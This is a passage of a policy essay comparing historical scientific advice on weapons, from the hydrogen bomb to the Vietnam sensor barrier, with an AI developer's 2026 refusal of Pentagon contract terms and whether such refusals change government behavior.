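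The General Advisory Committee (1949) put its technical findings and its recommendations on the hydrogen bomb in separate parts of its report. In the technical part, the committee described four steps needed to build the bomb and explained that only a full test could show whether a design worked. It estimated a "better than even chance" of success within five years. It noted that the bomb's power had no natural limit, because engineers could increase it by adding fuel.

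All eight members present opposed an all-out effort, but they gave different reasons. Six, including Oppenheimer, wrote that the bomb might become "a weapon of genocide" and that the United States should never produce it. They argued that building it would not stop the Soviet Union from doing so, and that America's stock of atomic bombs was enough to retaliate. Fermi and the physicist Isidor Rabi called the weapon "an evil thing considered in any light", but wanted American restraint to depend on a matching Soviet pledge. The whole committee asked the government to declassify enough about the weapon to explain the decision to the public.

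The commission was divided. It told Truman that it could not finally resolve the question in a report that the State Department later published in *Foreign Relations of the United States, 1949*. Truman took advice from a small group of senior officials and reportedly asked them whether the Russians could build a hydrogen bomb. On January 31, 1950, he announced that work on the bomb would continue. The United States exploded its first hydrogen device in November 1952, within the committee's five-year estimate. Herbert York, a physicist who had directed the country's second weapons laboratory, argued in *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb* that the committee's advice had been basically correct.

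The commission used Oppenheimer's advice against him. In December 1953 it suspended his security clearance, citing his past ties to Communists and his opposition to the hydrogen bomb. At the hearing the following spring, he testified that the committee had told the commission its opposition to the bomb could not be "unqualified and permanent". Time's *The Oppenheimer Case* reported that the commission's lawyer then asked whether he had signed a statement that "a super bomb should never be produced", and he had to agree that he had.

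The hearing board found Oppenheimer loyal but voted 2-1 against restoring his clearance, partly because of his conduct over the hydrogen bomb. The commissioners upheld the decision 4-1, citing his character and associations, and said they were not punishing his opinions. Their official reason may not have been the real one, and the same may be true in Anthropic's case.

### Bombing and sensors in Vietnam

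In the winter of 1965-66, George Kistiakowsky and Jerome Wiesner, former science advisers to presidents Eisenhower and Kennedy, wrote several letters to President Lyndon Johnson about the war in Vietnam. Wiesner told the journalist Elinor Langer that they got "a pointed brush-off" (Langer, *Presidential Advisors*). They had more success with the Pentagon, which agreed to pay for a study in the summer of 1966. The 47 scientists who took part worked through Jason, a group of academics who advised the Pentagon during their vacations.

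The scientists first examined the bombing of North Vietnam, which was meant to stop supplies reaching Communist forces in the South. *Pentagon Papers Part IV C 7 a*, part of the Pentagon's secret history of the war, reproduces their conclusion that the bombing had "no measurable direct effect" on the North's ability to support the fighting. Most military supplies came from the Soviet Union and China, and moving them took only a small part of the North's transport capacity. By July 1966 the bombing had done about $86 million in measurable damage, while the North had received $250 million to $400 million in aid in 1965 alone.

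The scientists also found no firm basis for saying that any feasible amount of bombing would make North Vietnam give up. In *An Insider's Account*, Seymour Deitchman, an analyst who worked on the study, wrote that John McNaughton, an assistant secretary of defense, was unhappy that the data were too poor to show whether he had a winning strategy. By Deitchman's account, McNaughton saw this as a failure of the study rather than a reason to rethink the strategy, which is reasoning that would let an official continue any policy as long as the evidence about it is poor.

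The scientists' other main proposal was a barrier to stop troops and trucks heading south. Roger Fisher, a Harvard law professor, had suggested a barrier to McNaughton in January 1966, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Igloo White* (2004). The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, objected that it would need six or seven army divisions and up to four years. Jason's version relied mostly on aircraft. Some would drop small mines and listening devices along the trails through Laos, and others would bomb whatever the devices detected. It would cost about $800 million a year and use 20 million mines a month.

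The scientists did not promise that the barrier would work. They expected the North Vietnamese to sweep the mines, deceive the sensors and find other routes, so the Americans would have to keep improving the system. Deitchman recalled, nearly 40 years later, that they gave Defense Secretary Robert McNamara odds of about one in twenty that it would work. Kistiakowsky told Langer that they had debated whether to present the plan at all, and had strongly urged a larger study by professionals first. McNamara thought that would take too long, and about two weeks after they briefed him, he put a general in charge of building the barrier.

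McNamara gave Johnson a more hopeful account. In October, *Memorandum From Secretary of Defense McNamara to President Johnson* recommended keeping the bombing at its current level of 12,000 attack flights a month, and quoted Jason's findings in an appendix. It also recommended the barrier. McNamara wrote that the barrier might not be fully effective at first, but that he believed it could "be made effective in time". He did not mention the odds. The Joint Chiefs opposed any limit on the bombing, which they called one of the president's "two trump cards". The bombing continued until 1968, even though a second Jason study in 1967 reached the same conclusion as the first, according to the Senate Committee on Foreign Relations' *Bombing As a Policy Tool in Vietnam* (1972).

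The military never finished the barrier. In January 1968 it sent the sensors meant for the Vietnam section to Khe Sanh, a Marine base under siege, where they worked very well. The Pentagon canceled the Vietnam section in 1969. In Laos, a network of about 20,000 sensors sent signals to a center in Thailand, which helped direct air strikes on the trails. Kistiakowsky and Wiesner had wanted a less destructive alternative to bombing, but the Air Force command in Saigon ruled that the sensors would add to its other attacks, not replace them. The command claimed to have destroyed or damaged 20,000 trucks in the dry season of 1970-71. Senate staff noted that its claims for one year far exceeded the number of trucks the US embassy believed North Vietnam had.

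Kistiakowsky told Langer that he had resigned as a Pentagon consultant with a letter saying he "vehemently opposed" the Vietnam policy. At the time, however, The Harvard Crimson's *Kistiakowsky Resigns As Pentagon Advisor* reported that he criticized the war but would not connect his views with his resignation. Protesters targeted Jason's members when the public learned of their work, and several left. One who stayed told Web of Stories that a colleague had resigned because he disliked any association with the government at that time, not because of the barrier in particular.

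### Nuclear weapons in Vietnam

That same summer, four of the Jason scientists studied whether the United States should use tactical nuclear weapons to close the mountain passes on the supply route, which some military planners had casually suggested. The scientists concluded that starting to use these weapons could hurt the United States much more than its enemies. When Deitchman returned to the Pentagon that fall, he heard no more such talk and inferred that McNamara had stopped it. If he is right, this was the most successful advice in the study, although few people knew about it for decades.

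The idea returned in early 1968, when a general said publicly that tactical nuclear weapons could save Khe Sanh. Kistiakowsky, Rabi and James Killian, who had all advised Eisenhower on science, sent the former president a telegram warning against it, and Eisenhower raised the matter with Johnson. Within two days, McNamara phoned each scientist to say that there was no planning to use nuclear weapons, "even contingency planning". But Peter Hayes, who interviewed Deitchman in 2003, cited memoranda from February 1, 1968, in which the chairman of the Joint Chiefs asked for a study of nuclear options at Khe Sanh. McNamara may not have known about the request, or may have called it off before he phoned, but the scientists had no way to check what he told them.

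### Advisers who went public

Until the early 1960s, scientists with access to secrets almost never discussed defense policy in public. Kistiakowsky hesitated even to testify for the 1963 treaty limiting nuclear tests, though the administration had asked him to. This changed with the arguments over missile defense and a supersonic airliner.

In 1967 McNamara invited all the former presidential science advisers and directors of Pentagon research to the White House to discuss a system for shooting down nuclear missiles. According to Wiesner, they all opposed a large system and, as far as he could recall, a smaller one too. Johnson approved the smaller one anyway, and Wiesner felt that McNamara had "misused" the group's position to support it. Wiesner stopped working inside the government and began to campaign against the system.

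Richard Garwin, an IBM physicist who had helped design the first hydrogen device, both advised the government and campaigned in public. In March 1968 he and the physicist Hans Bethe published an article on missile defense in *Scientific American*. Garwin's memoir, *My Seven Decades of Science "Advising"*, describes it as a public summary of their work on panels of the President's Science Advisory Committee. The article explained how an attacker could defeat such a system cheaply, for instance with decoys. In August 1969 the Senate came within one vote of stopping President Richard Nixon's version. In 1972 a treaty with the Soviet Union restricted missile defenses. Wiesner thought the public debate had limited the cost to a couple of billion dollars instead of 40 or 50 billion.

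The supersonic airliner was a civilian project, but the dispute over it shows what can happen when an adviser contradicts his own government. President Kennedy announced the project in June 1963, shortly after a committee under Vice President Johnson recommended it. Britain and France were already developing Concorde, and Pan American had just taken options on six of them, according to Primack and von Hippel's *Advice and Dissent*. In 1969 Nixon asked his science adviser, Lee DuBridge, for an "independent assessment" of the American project. DuBridge gave the job to a panel under Garwin, which recommended that the government stop funding the project. The White House kept the report secret and asked Congress for more money.

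Garwin then testified to Congress against the airliner, using public information. He said that a single plane would make as much noise at takeoff as 50 jumbo jets. Some people in government thought it improper for a presidential adviser to oppose the president's policy in public. Wiesner partly agreed. He told Langer that a full-time official who wants to fight the administration should resign, but that the country would make worse decisions if part-time advisers had to keep quiet.

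Congress ended the funding in March 1971. An environmentalist had sued for the Garwin report, and in April a federal appeals court overturned a ruling that had let the White House withhold it. The government then released the report, according to the Environmental Law Reporter's *Garwin Report Release Moots Soucie v. David* (1971). By then Congress had made its decision, with the help of Garwin's testimony but without his report.

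In January 1973 Nixon abolished both the President's Science Advisory Committee and the White House office that supported it. The committee's 18 members met two days a month and supervised panels of several hundred scientists. Many scientists blamed the decision on members who had spoken out publicly, and the White House had certainly resented Garwin. But the committee's influence had been declining for years. Wiesner said that Johnson was already estranged from it because its members had opposed his plans for space and the airliner. Physics Today's *Scientists, Security, and Lessons from the Cold War* adds that the armed services had developed their own technical experts and politicians had become less willing to let technical constraints limit policy. Congress created a new White House science office in 1976, but it did not restore the old committee's independent standing.

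In the 1980s, some scientists refused to take part at all. After President Ronald Reagan proposed a vast missile shield in 1983, physicists at Cornell and the University of Illinois circulated a pledge not to seek or accept money from the program. Several thousand academics had signed by 1986, including more than half the faculty of the country's leading physics departments. Giving up research money made it hard to accuse them of self-interest, though some might never have applied for it.

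The computer scientist David Parnas resigned from one of the shield program's advisory panels in 1985, arguing that nobody could trust the shield's software because nobody could test it under the conditions of a real attack. The program continued despite the pledge and Parnas's resignation, though Congress repeatedly gave it less money than Reagan asked for.

### The advice officials used

Officials often accepted the part of a report that gave them a weapon and ignored the part that limited its use. In 1945 they followed the Scientific Panel's advice to use the atomic bomb on Japan but not its advice to consult other countries first. In 1949 the General Advisory Committee recommended producing more bomb material and developing smaller atomic weapons for the battlefield. The government did both, but it also built the hydrogen bomb, which the committee had opposed. In 1966 McNamara adopted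 the barrier Jason proposed, but the bombing continued despite Jason's finding that it was ineffective.

Officials acting in good faith can still adopt the tools scientists propose without adopting the limits. McNamara trusted the findings on bombing and could start building the barrier on his own authority, but to reduce the bombing he had to persuade Johnson, against the advice of the Joint Chiefs. One enthusiastic official is usually enough to get a new tool adopted, but a limit has to overcome opposition from people who already depend on the activity. If a developer told the Pentagon that Claude could sort intelligence reports well as long as analysts checked its results, the Pentagon might adopt the sorting quickly and drop the checking when analysts were short of time.

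Advice also tends to lose its stated uncertainty as it passes to more senior officials. Wiesner said that the summaries reaching senior officials "didn't show the true uncertainty" in the underlying data. McNamara's description of the barrier is an example, if Deitchman remembered the odds correctly. A developer could reduce this risk by putting its most important caveat in the same sentence as its main finding.

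### Whether neutrality brought influence

These cases give only limited support to the idea that advisers gain influence by staying neutral. The Scientific Panel claimed no political competence, and the government followed its advice to use the bomb, but the Interim Committee had reached the same decision two weeks earlier. Lindemann was far from neutral, yet he had more influence than Tizard because Churchill trusted him.

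Jason's study of the bombing is the best evidence for neutrality. Most of the scientists disliked the war, but they argued from tonnage, costs and intelligence estimates, and the Pentagon's history says that they had a "powerful and perhaps decisive influence" on McNamara. But McNamara had already lost faith in the bombing by spring 1966, before the study began. The scientists gave him evidence for a view he was already reaching, and he could not persuade the president to agree.

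Neutrality could also have worked against what the advisers wanted. If the General Advisory Committee had reported only technical facts in 1949, Truman would have learned that the hydrogen bomb had a better than even chance of working within five years. Since he seems to have cared mostly about whether the Russians could build one, this estimate would have been an argument for going ahead. An adviser who objects to a weapon because it might work cannot express that objection as a technical finding, and neither can a developer that objects to accurate mass surveillance.

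Advisers who went public did better when someone other than the president had to approve the project. Congress voted on money for the airliner and missile defense, so Garwin could argue against both projects to people with the power to stop them. He could do so without revealing secrets, because the physics of decoys and the noise of jet engines were public knowledge. Franck had no such audience in 1945, because only a few members of Congress knew that the bomb existed.

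### What dissent cost

The other advisers who signed the 1949 statements fared much better than Oppenheimer, whose case suggests that dissent could be ruinous. Rabi succeeded him as chairman of the committee and later advised Eisenhower. DuBridge, who had also written that the United States should never produce the hydrogen bomb, became Nixon's science adviser 20 years later. Unlike them, Oppenheimer had close past ties to Communists and a powerful enemy in Lewis Strauss, the commission's chairman, who had supported the hydrogen bomb. Strauss and his allies could use Oppenheimer's advice against him because he was vulnerable for these other reasons.

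Advisers usually lost access for dissent alone, though Kistiakowsky kept other government posts after giving up his Pentagon work on the war, and Garwin continued to advise the government for decades. The most serious loss may have been the President's Science Advisory Committee, since future presidents went without its advice on every other subject too. Officials who expect their advisers to campaign against them may choose more compliant ones. But a committee that never contradicts the president in public may be of little use to Congress, which had to vote on the airliner without seeing a taxpayer-funded report.

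### How far the comparison reaches

These few famous cases can show how advice fails but not how often, because most are famous for something going wrong. Advice that officials quietly accept leaves fewer traces. Kistiakowsky mentioned in passing that he had helped Eisenhower's administration reject an earlier supersonic airliner around 1960, and few people remember it because nobody fought over it in public. Several accounts also come from the advisers themselves, who had reasons to remember their advice as wiser or more influential than it was.

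The scientists also had less leverage than AI developers have when officials ignore their advice. The government owned the atomic bombs, so Franck could not have refused to deliver one. Anthropic owns Claude and trains each new version, so the Pentagon needs its cooperation.

AI developers also have a stronger financial interest in the outcome than the scientists did. The closest parallel may be a meeting of the Interim Committee on June 1, 1945. According to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*, executives from DuPont, Westinghouse, Union Carbide and Tennessee Eastman, whose companies had helped build the bomb project, attended to give the views of business. The committee mainly asked them how long the Soviet Union would need to build similar plants, a question on which their industrial experience was valuable. Franck's committee had no contracts to lose by advising against using the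 bomb.

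## Whether refusing changes what governments do

Owning the model gives a developer leverage only if the government cannot easily replace the model. According to the substitution argument, the government usually can, by buying an equivalent from a company that does not refuse. In the mild version of the argument, refusing is useless, while in the stronger version it does harm because the company that takes over the work will be less careful.

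Anthropic uses the stronger version to explain why it builds advanced AI. It says that powerful AI is coming regardless, and that developers focused on safety should be at the frontier instead of leaving it to others. Critics can fairly ask why the company didn't follow the same reasoning and sign the Pentagon's clause.

### An example with invented numbers

Suppose an agency wants a model to analyze purchased records about Americans, and it will accept no limits beyond the law. If a developer sold it a model on those terms, there would be an 8 percent chance that officials would misuse it. If the developer refused and a less careful company sold the agency a model instead, the chance would be 10 percent. If no other company did, the agency would have no model and the chance would be zero.

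Let *p* be the probability that a substitute appears. Refusing leaves a 10 × *p* percent chance of misuse, which is lower than the 8 percent chance from staying only if *p* is below 80 percent. A developer that thinks it has a 50 percent chance of being replaced should refuse, since that leaves a 5 percent chance of misuse. If it is 95 percent sure that a rival will take the work, refusing leaves a 9.5 percent chance, so it should stay.

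The threshold is the ratio of the two risks, 8 to 10, so it depends on how much worse the substitute would be. If a developer that has given up its limits is no more careful than its rival, both risks are 10 percent and refusing never does worse than staying. A company that says it must stay to keep the work from a less careful developer therefore has to explain what it would still do differently, such as warning officials about failures or supplying a model that makes fewer mistakes. It has a financial reason to overestimate that difference.

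The agency's chance of finding a substitute also depends on the number of capable rivals. If each rival has a 50 percent chance of accepting, independently of the others, the agency's chance is 75 percent with two rivals and 87.5 percent with three. In this example, the developer should refuse if it has two rivals and stay if it has three.

Even when a substitute is certain, a delay before it is ready can change whether refusing lowers the risk. Suppose the contract runs for two years, the risk builds up evenly, and the substitute needs six months to get ready. If the agency has no model in the meantime, refusing leaves 18/24 of the 10 percent risk, or 7.5 percent, which is slightly better than staying. If the agency keeps using the old model while it waits, those six months add 2 percentage points, for a total of about 9.5 percent.

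### Google and Project Maven

People often cite Google's withdrawal from Project Maven as proof that refusing is useless. The Pentagon began the project in 2017 to have software identify objects such as vehicles in drone footage, and Google worked on it as a subcontractor. Journalists revealed Google's role in March 2018. About 4,000 employees signed a letter asking the company to leave, and about a dozen resigned. In June Google told its staff it would finish the contract, which ran until March 2019, but not renew it.

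After Google decided to leave Project Maven, the work moved to other companies. Several contractors were already part of the project, and the Pentagon had nine months to make arrangements. By the end of 2019, reporters had found that Anduril had joined and that Palantir had taken over work Google gave up. In May 2024 the Army awarded Palantir a contract worth up to $480 million for the Maven Smart System, the targeting and intelligence software that grew out of the project. Google's original share was reportedly worth about $9 million. Its departure may have delayed Maven, but the project still became far larger.

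The protest had more effect on rules than on the project. Google's pledge not to build AI for weapons lasted until 2025. The responsible AI principles that came out of the Pentagon's listening tour apply to every supplier, so they cover more companies than Google's refusal did. But they are much weaker than the employees' demand that Google stay out of "the business of war".

### Qwest and the call records

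In May 2006 USA Today reported that AT&T, Verizon and BellSouth had been giving the NSA records of their customers' calls since shortly after the attacks of September 11, 2001. Verizon and BellSouth disputed the report. Qwest, which provided local phone service in 14 western states, had refused. According to the newspaper, Qwest's lawyers were worried that the NSA had no court order, and the agency declined to ask the FISA court for one. A lawyer for Joseph Nacchio, Qwest's chief executive until 2002, confirmed the refusal.

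The collection continued without Qwest, but no other phone company had all of Qwest's records. AT&T would have a record of a Qwest customer's call to an AT&T customer, but not of a call between two neighbors who both used Qwest. The refusal therefore kept calls like the neighbors' out of the program, at least while the refusal lasted. From 2006 the government relied on secret court orders to obtain call records, and a company could no longer simply refuse.

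A language model is more like a phone company's labor, which a government can get elsewhere, than its records, which only the company has. The Pentagon can ask Grok to do what it asked Claude to do. The results may be worse, but the task does not depend on anything that only Anthropic has.

Nacchio claimed that the government punished Qwest. In court papers unsealed in October 2007, he said that at a meeting on February 27, 2001, more than six months before the attacks, the NSA asked him to take part in something he considered illegal. He said the agency withheld contracts worth hundreds of millions of dollars after he refused. It is unclear whether the request was for the same call records that USA Today described.

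Nacchio made this claim while fighting a conviction for insider trading. Prosecutors had persuaded a jury that he sold Qwest stock knowing that the company was likely to miss its financial targets. He argued that he had expected secret government contracts to make up the difference. The jury never heard the evidence about those contracts, an appeals court upheld his conviction in 2009, and no court has found that the NSA retaliated. Agencies also drop bidders for many ordinary reasons. His account is possible, but the evidence for it is much weaker than in Anthropic's case, where officials publicly expressed anger at the company.

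### Starlink and the attack on Sevastopol

SpaceX's refusal in 2022 had a more immediate effect because Ukraine had no equivalent service to turn to. Ukrainian forces depended on Starlink, the company's satellite internet service, which did not work near Russian-occupied Crimea. That September, Ukraine sent sea drones packed with explosives toward the Russian fleet at Sevastopol and asked SpaceX's chief executive, Elon Musk, to extend the coverage. Musk refused, and later wrote that agreeing would have made SpaceX "explicitly complicit in a major act of war". Walter Isaacson initially reported in his biography of Musk that Musk had ordered engineers to switch off existing coverage, but corrected this after Musk said it had never been on.

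By Isaacson's account, the drones lost their connection and washed ashore. This only delayed the attack by weeks. Ukraine struck ships at Sevastopol with aerial and sea drones on October 29, and over the following year its drones and missiles drove much of the fleet to ports farther east.

Musk refused a foreign government's request for help in a war the US had not joined. He later said he would have switched the service on if the US president had ordered it, so we can infer little from the episode about whether he would refuse his own government. But it showed officials how much could depend on one executive. In 2023 the Pentagon signed its own contract for Starlink service in Ukraine, and Musk said the US government would control Starshield, a separate military version of the network. The refusal gained Musk a few weeks and left his company with less influence over later military uses.

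### Microsoft and Unit 8200

In August 2025 the Guardian and two Israeli publications, +972 Magazine and Local Call, reported that Unit 8200, Israel's counterpart to the NSA, was storing recordings of huge numbers of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's cloud. Microsoft, whose terms of service forbid using its technology for mass surveillance of civilians, hired outside lawyers to investigate. On September 25 its president, Brad Smith, announced that the company had disabled some cloud storage and AI services for a unit of Israel's defense ministry.

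The surveillance probably continued elsewhere after Microsoft's cutoff. The Guardian reported that Unit 8200 took the recordings off Microsoft's servers within days of the first story, and that intelligence sources said it planned to put them on Amazon's cloud. Microsoft announced the cutoff seven weeks after that story. An Israeli official said the cutoff did not damage the military's operations. Microsoft also kept providing other services to the Israeli military.

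Smith said Microsoft had relied on its own business records and had not looked at the customer's content, and he credited the Guardian's reporting. A review Microsoft published in May had found no evidence that the military had used its technology to harm people in Gaza. The contractual ban worked here only after journalists found the breach, and finding one on a classified American network would have been much harder.

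### Who replaced Claude

When Hegseth gave Anthropic his ultimatum in February 2026, the Pentagon had had contracts with Google, OpenAI and xAI since July 2025. According to Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute*, all three had agreed to do their Pentagon work, which was then unclassified, without the guardrails that apply to ordinary users. A senior official said that one had accepted "all lawful purposes" and the other two were more flexible than Anthropic. But he conceded that replacing Claude quickly would be difficult, because the other companies were "just behind" in specialized government applications.

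Deals for classified work followed quickly. xAI's was reported on February 23, the day before Hegseth's meeting with Amodei, and OpenAI announced its deal on February 27. Google's allows "any lawful government purpose", according to a Reuters story in Hiru News' *Pentagon reaches agreements with leading AI companies*. On May 1 the Pentagon announced agreements with eight companies. The Pentagon said they had accepted "any lawful use", according to a New York Times story carried by the Miami Herald. The War Department's *Classified Networks AI Agreements* uses the phrase "lawful operational use" and names SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle.

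Not all eight companies that the Pentagon cleared could replace Claude. Michael, the under secretary who negotiated with Anthropic, described Microsoft and Amazon Web Services as infrastructure companies, and Warren pointed out that Reflection had not yet released a model to the public. Some of the companies were still working out the details of their contracts, according to a Pentagon spokesperson quoted in Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026). The developers most similar to Anthropic were still the three that had signed in July 2025. Those three were enough to replace Claude, and at least one of them had accepted the Pentagon's terms before the Pentagon punished any company for refusing them.

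No one outside the government can confirm that all eight companies accepted identical terms. Warren asked Hegseth whether the contracts differ and whether any company got narrower language than Anthropic was offered. If one did, the Pentagon objected more to Anthropic itself than to limits on how it uses models.

### How long Claude stayed

The military used Claude in the attack on Iran the weekend after Trump's ban and kept using it afterward, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's Claude AI being used in Iran war by U.S. military*. In mid-March, Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said it would take more than a month even to begin moving those operations to other models, Bloomberg's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026) reported. Staff had to disconnect Claude from each system separately. Kahn, the former Pentagon official, told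 Scientific American that even installing Microsoft Office there "takes months and months and months".

Some parts of the military moved faster. On March 20 a Marine Corps colonel told the defense publication Janes that the service would not use Claude in the Maven Smart System (Rozouvan and Barton, *US Marine Corps will not be using Claude AI LLMs*). The 180 days that the Pentagon had given its components ran out on September 1. On September 10 Michael said that about 90 percent of the military's classified work had moved off Claude, that all of the Maven and Palantir work had moved "months ago", and that the rest would follow by the end of the month (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). On October 11 Palantir's chief technology officer, Shyam Sankar, said on CBS that Claude had "already been replaced" without any effect on operations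 (Stan, 2026, *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI*).

Claude therefore stayed in use on classified networks for more than six months after the ban. Michael and Sankar both have reasons to make the change sound easy, since Michael fought Anthropic in court and Sankar sells the software that now runs the replacements. Michael also said that Maven's users liked the newer ChatGPT models much better than Claude and found Grok much faster, but he gave no test results. Even so, the ban never left the military without a model, because the Pentagon kept Claude until the replacements were ready, as Anthropic had offered to let it do. This matches the case in the invented example where a delay does nothing to reduce the risk.

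The Pentagon also had a strong reason to keep using AI. Sankar said that planning 1,000 strikes for a single day once took 50 people two weeks, and that one person can now do it in four hours with AI. Even if he exaggerated the time saved several times over, few commanders would return to the old method just because a supplier had objected to a different use of AI.

Anthropic had been willing to support most of the work that moved. Maven's users were analyzing intelligence and planning strikes that people approved, and neither of Anthropic's red lines covered those uses. The public record does not show whether the Pentagon has used any company's model for either of the purposes Anthropic prohibited, so it is not publicly known whether those uses stopped, moved or never began.

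### What the Pentagon changed

The Pentagon changed how it buys AI so that it no longer relies on a single model. Michael told reporters in September that relying on one had been a mistake "independent of whether we had a dispute with Anthropic". But in May, he had said on CNBC that it was irresponsible to rely on any one partner, and in the same sentence complained that the one partner hadn't wanted to work the way the Pentagon did. The Maduro raid and the refusal probably sped up a change that some officials already wanted. The change weakens the next refusal, because the Pentagon can drop one of several models on its classified networks much faster than it dropped Claude.

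The government did not give up the "any lawful use" clause. Its only public concession on terms was a ban on deliberately tracking Americans, which was added to OpenAI's contract. Anthropic's refusal probably helped bring this about by making surveillance a public issue. OpenAI's contract may therefore contain a limit it would have lacked if Anthropic had quietly signed. Lawyers doubt how much that limit forbids, but the substitution argument leaves out such effects.

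The government remained divided about Anthropic, as Curi reported in *Top Pentagon official reaffirms Anthropic blacklist despite Lutnick comments* (2026). A company is harder to replace when it has something its rivals cannot match, which may be why the NSA reportedly used Mythos despite the ban.

### Why AI firms sell to the Pentagon

How easily the Pentagon finds substitutes also depends on why companies stay out of defense work. If most stay out on principle, a refusal by a leading developer might leave few willing rivals. If they stay out because contracts are slow and complicated, the Pentagon can recruit more suppliers by simplifying its contracting.

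The best evidence comes from Bowne's 2023 doctoral thesis, *Attracting Commercial Artificial Intelligence Firms to Support National Security through Collaborative Contracts*, which he posted online in 2025. Bowne, an American military officer and lawyer, surveyed business decision-makers at AI firms that varied in size, age, location and experience with the Pentagon, then interviewed some of them about the reasons for their views. The survey also asked about ethics, including whether firms trusted the Pentagon to use AI ethically and were comfortable with lethal uses of their own technology.

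Bowne found that AI firms see the Pentagon as an attractive customer, but he concluded that its contract law and purchasing procedures are among the biggest obstacles to working with it. Firms prefer contracts that they can negotiate, that the Pentagon awards promptly, and that let them revise a product as they go. He recommends wider use of "other transaction" agreements like those of July 2025.

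This supports the substitution argument, since it suggests that many firms would sell if selling were easier. But Bowne collected his evidence before "any lawful use" became the Pentagon's standard term, and a firm that dislikes the Pentagon may be less likely to answer a survey about selling to it. Only a few companies can train a model comparable to Claude, so the views of AI firms in general are a limited guide to what those few will do. His findings also suggest a drawback of Hegseth's policy, because firms want to negotiate and a mandatory clause prevents them from negotiating one of the terms they might most want to discuss.

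### Reasons to refuse even if someone else will sell

The invented example compares only the chance of misuse, and it leaves out other good reasons a developer could have to refuse, such as avoiding complicity. In 1973 the philosopher Bernard Williams described George, an unemployed chemist who opposes chemical and biological weapons and is offered a job researching them. If George declines, the job will go to a more zealous man. Williams thought that George should take the job if only outcomes mattered, but that judging by outcomes alone ignores his special responsibility for what he himself does. On this view, Anthropic could have good reason to decline to help build profiles of Americans even if it knew that xAI would agree.

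Complicity can't settle every case, though. If George could slow the research by working badly, or warn the public about it, taking the job might be the better choice even for someone who accepts Williams's point. The argument from complicity is strongest when the developer would do the objectionable thing itself and could not limit it. A company that supplies a classified network under an "any lawful use" clause is close to that position.

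A refusal can also set a precedent that changes what other companies do. The calculation with two or three rivals assumed that each decides independently, but they watch one another. Employees at OpenAI and Google publicly supported Anthropic, which made it somewhat harder for their employers to accept the same terms without comment. If one refusal lowered each of three rivals' chance of accepting from 50 to 40 percent, the chance that at least one would accept would fall from 87.5 to 78.4 percent, just below the threshold in the example. But a refusal can also make a rival more eager to sell because it sees an opening, as OpenAI may have when it signed within hours.

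Lawmakers may also learn from a refusal, because giving up a large contract is stronger evidence that a company worries about surveillance than saying so. In her July letter, Warren asks about both subjects of Anthropic's red lines, and the dispute gave her a concrete case to cite. If a refusal made a law even slightly more likely, that could matter more than the lost contract, because a law would also bind the companies that replace the one that refused. But this benefit is speculative until Congress acts, and a company could send much of the same signal by testifying.

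Retaliation weakens the case for refusing. The example assumes that a developer loses nothing by refusing, but Anthropic lost far more than the contract, including its chance to make military uses of its own model safer. Michigan Public's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* reported Judge Lin's finding that officials wanted "to make a public example out of Anthropic". If such a punishment frightens other companies, the government is more likely to find a substitute the next time a developer refuses.

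Developers could protect themselves by refusing together. If all four frontier developers had rejected the clause in February, the Pentagon would have had nobody to switch to and would have found it hard to exclude them all. But competitors who agree not to sell on certain terms risk an antitrust case, and the democratic objection to private vetoes would be strongest against a joint refusal. Each company can still decide separately and publish its reasons, which lets others follow without an agreement.
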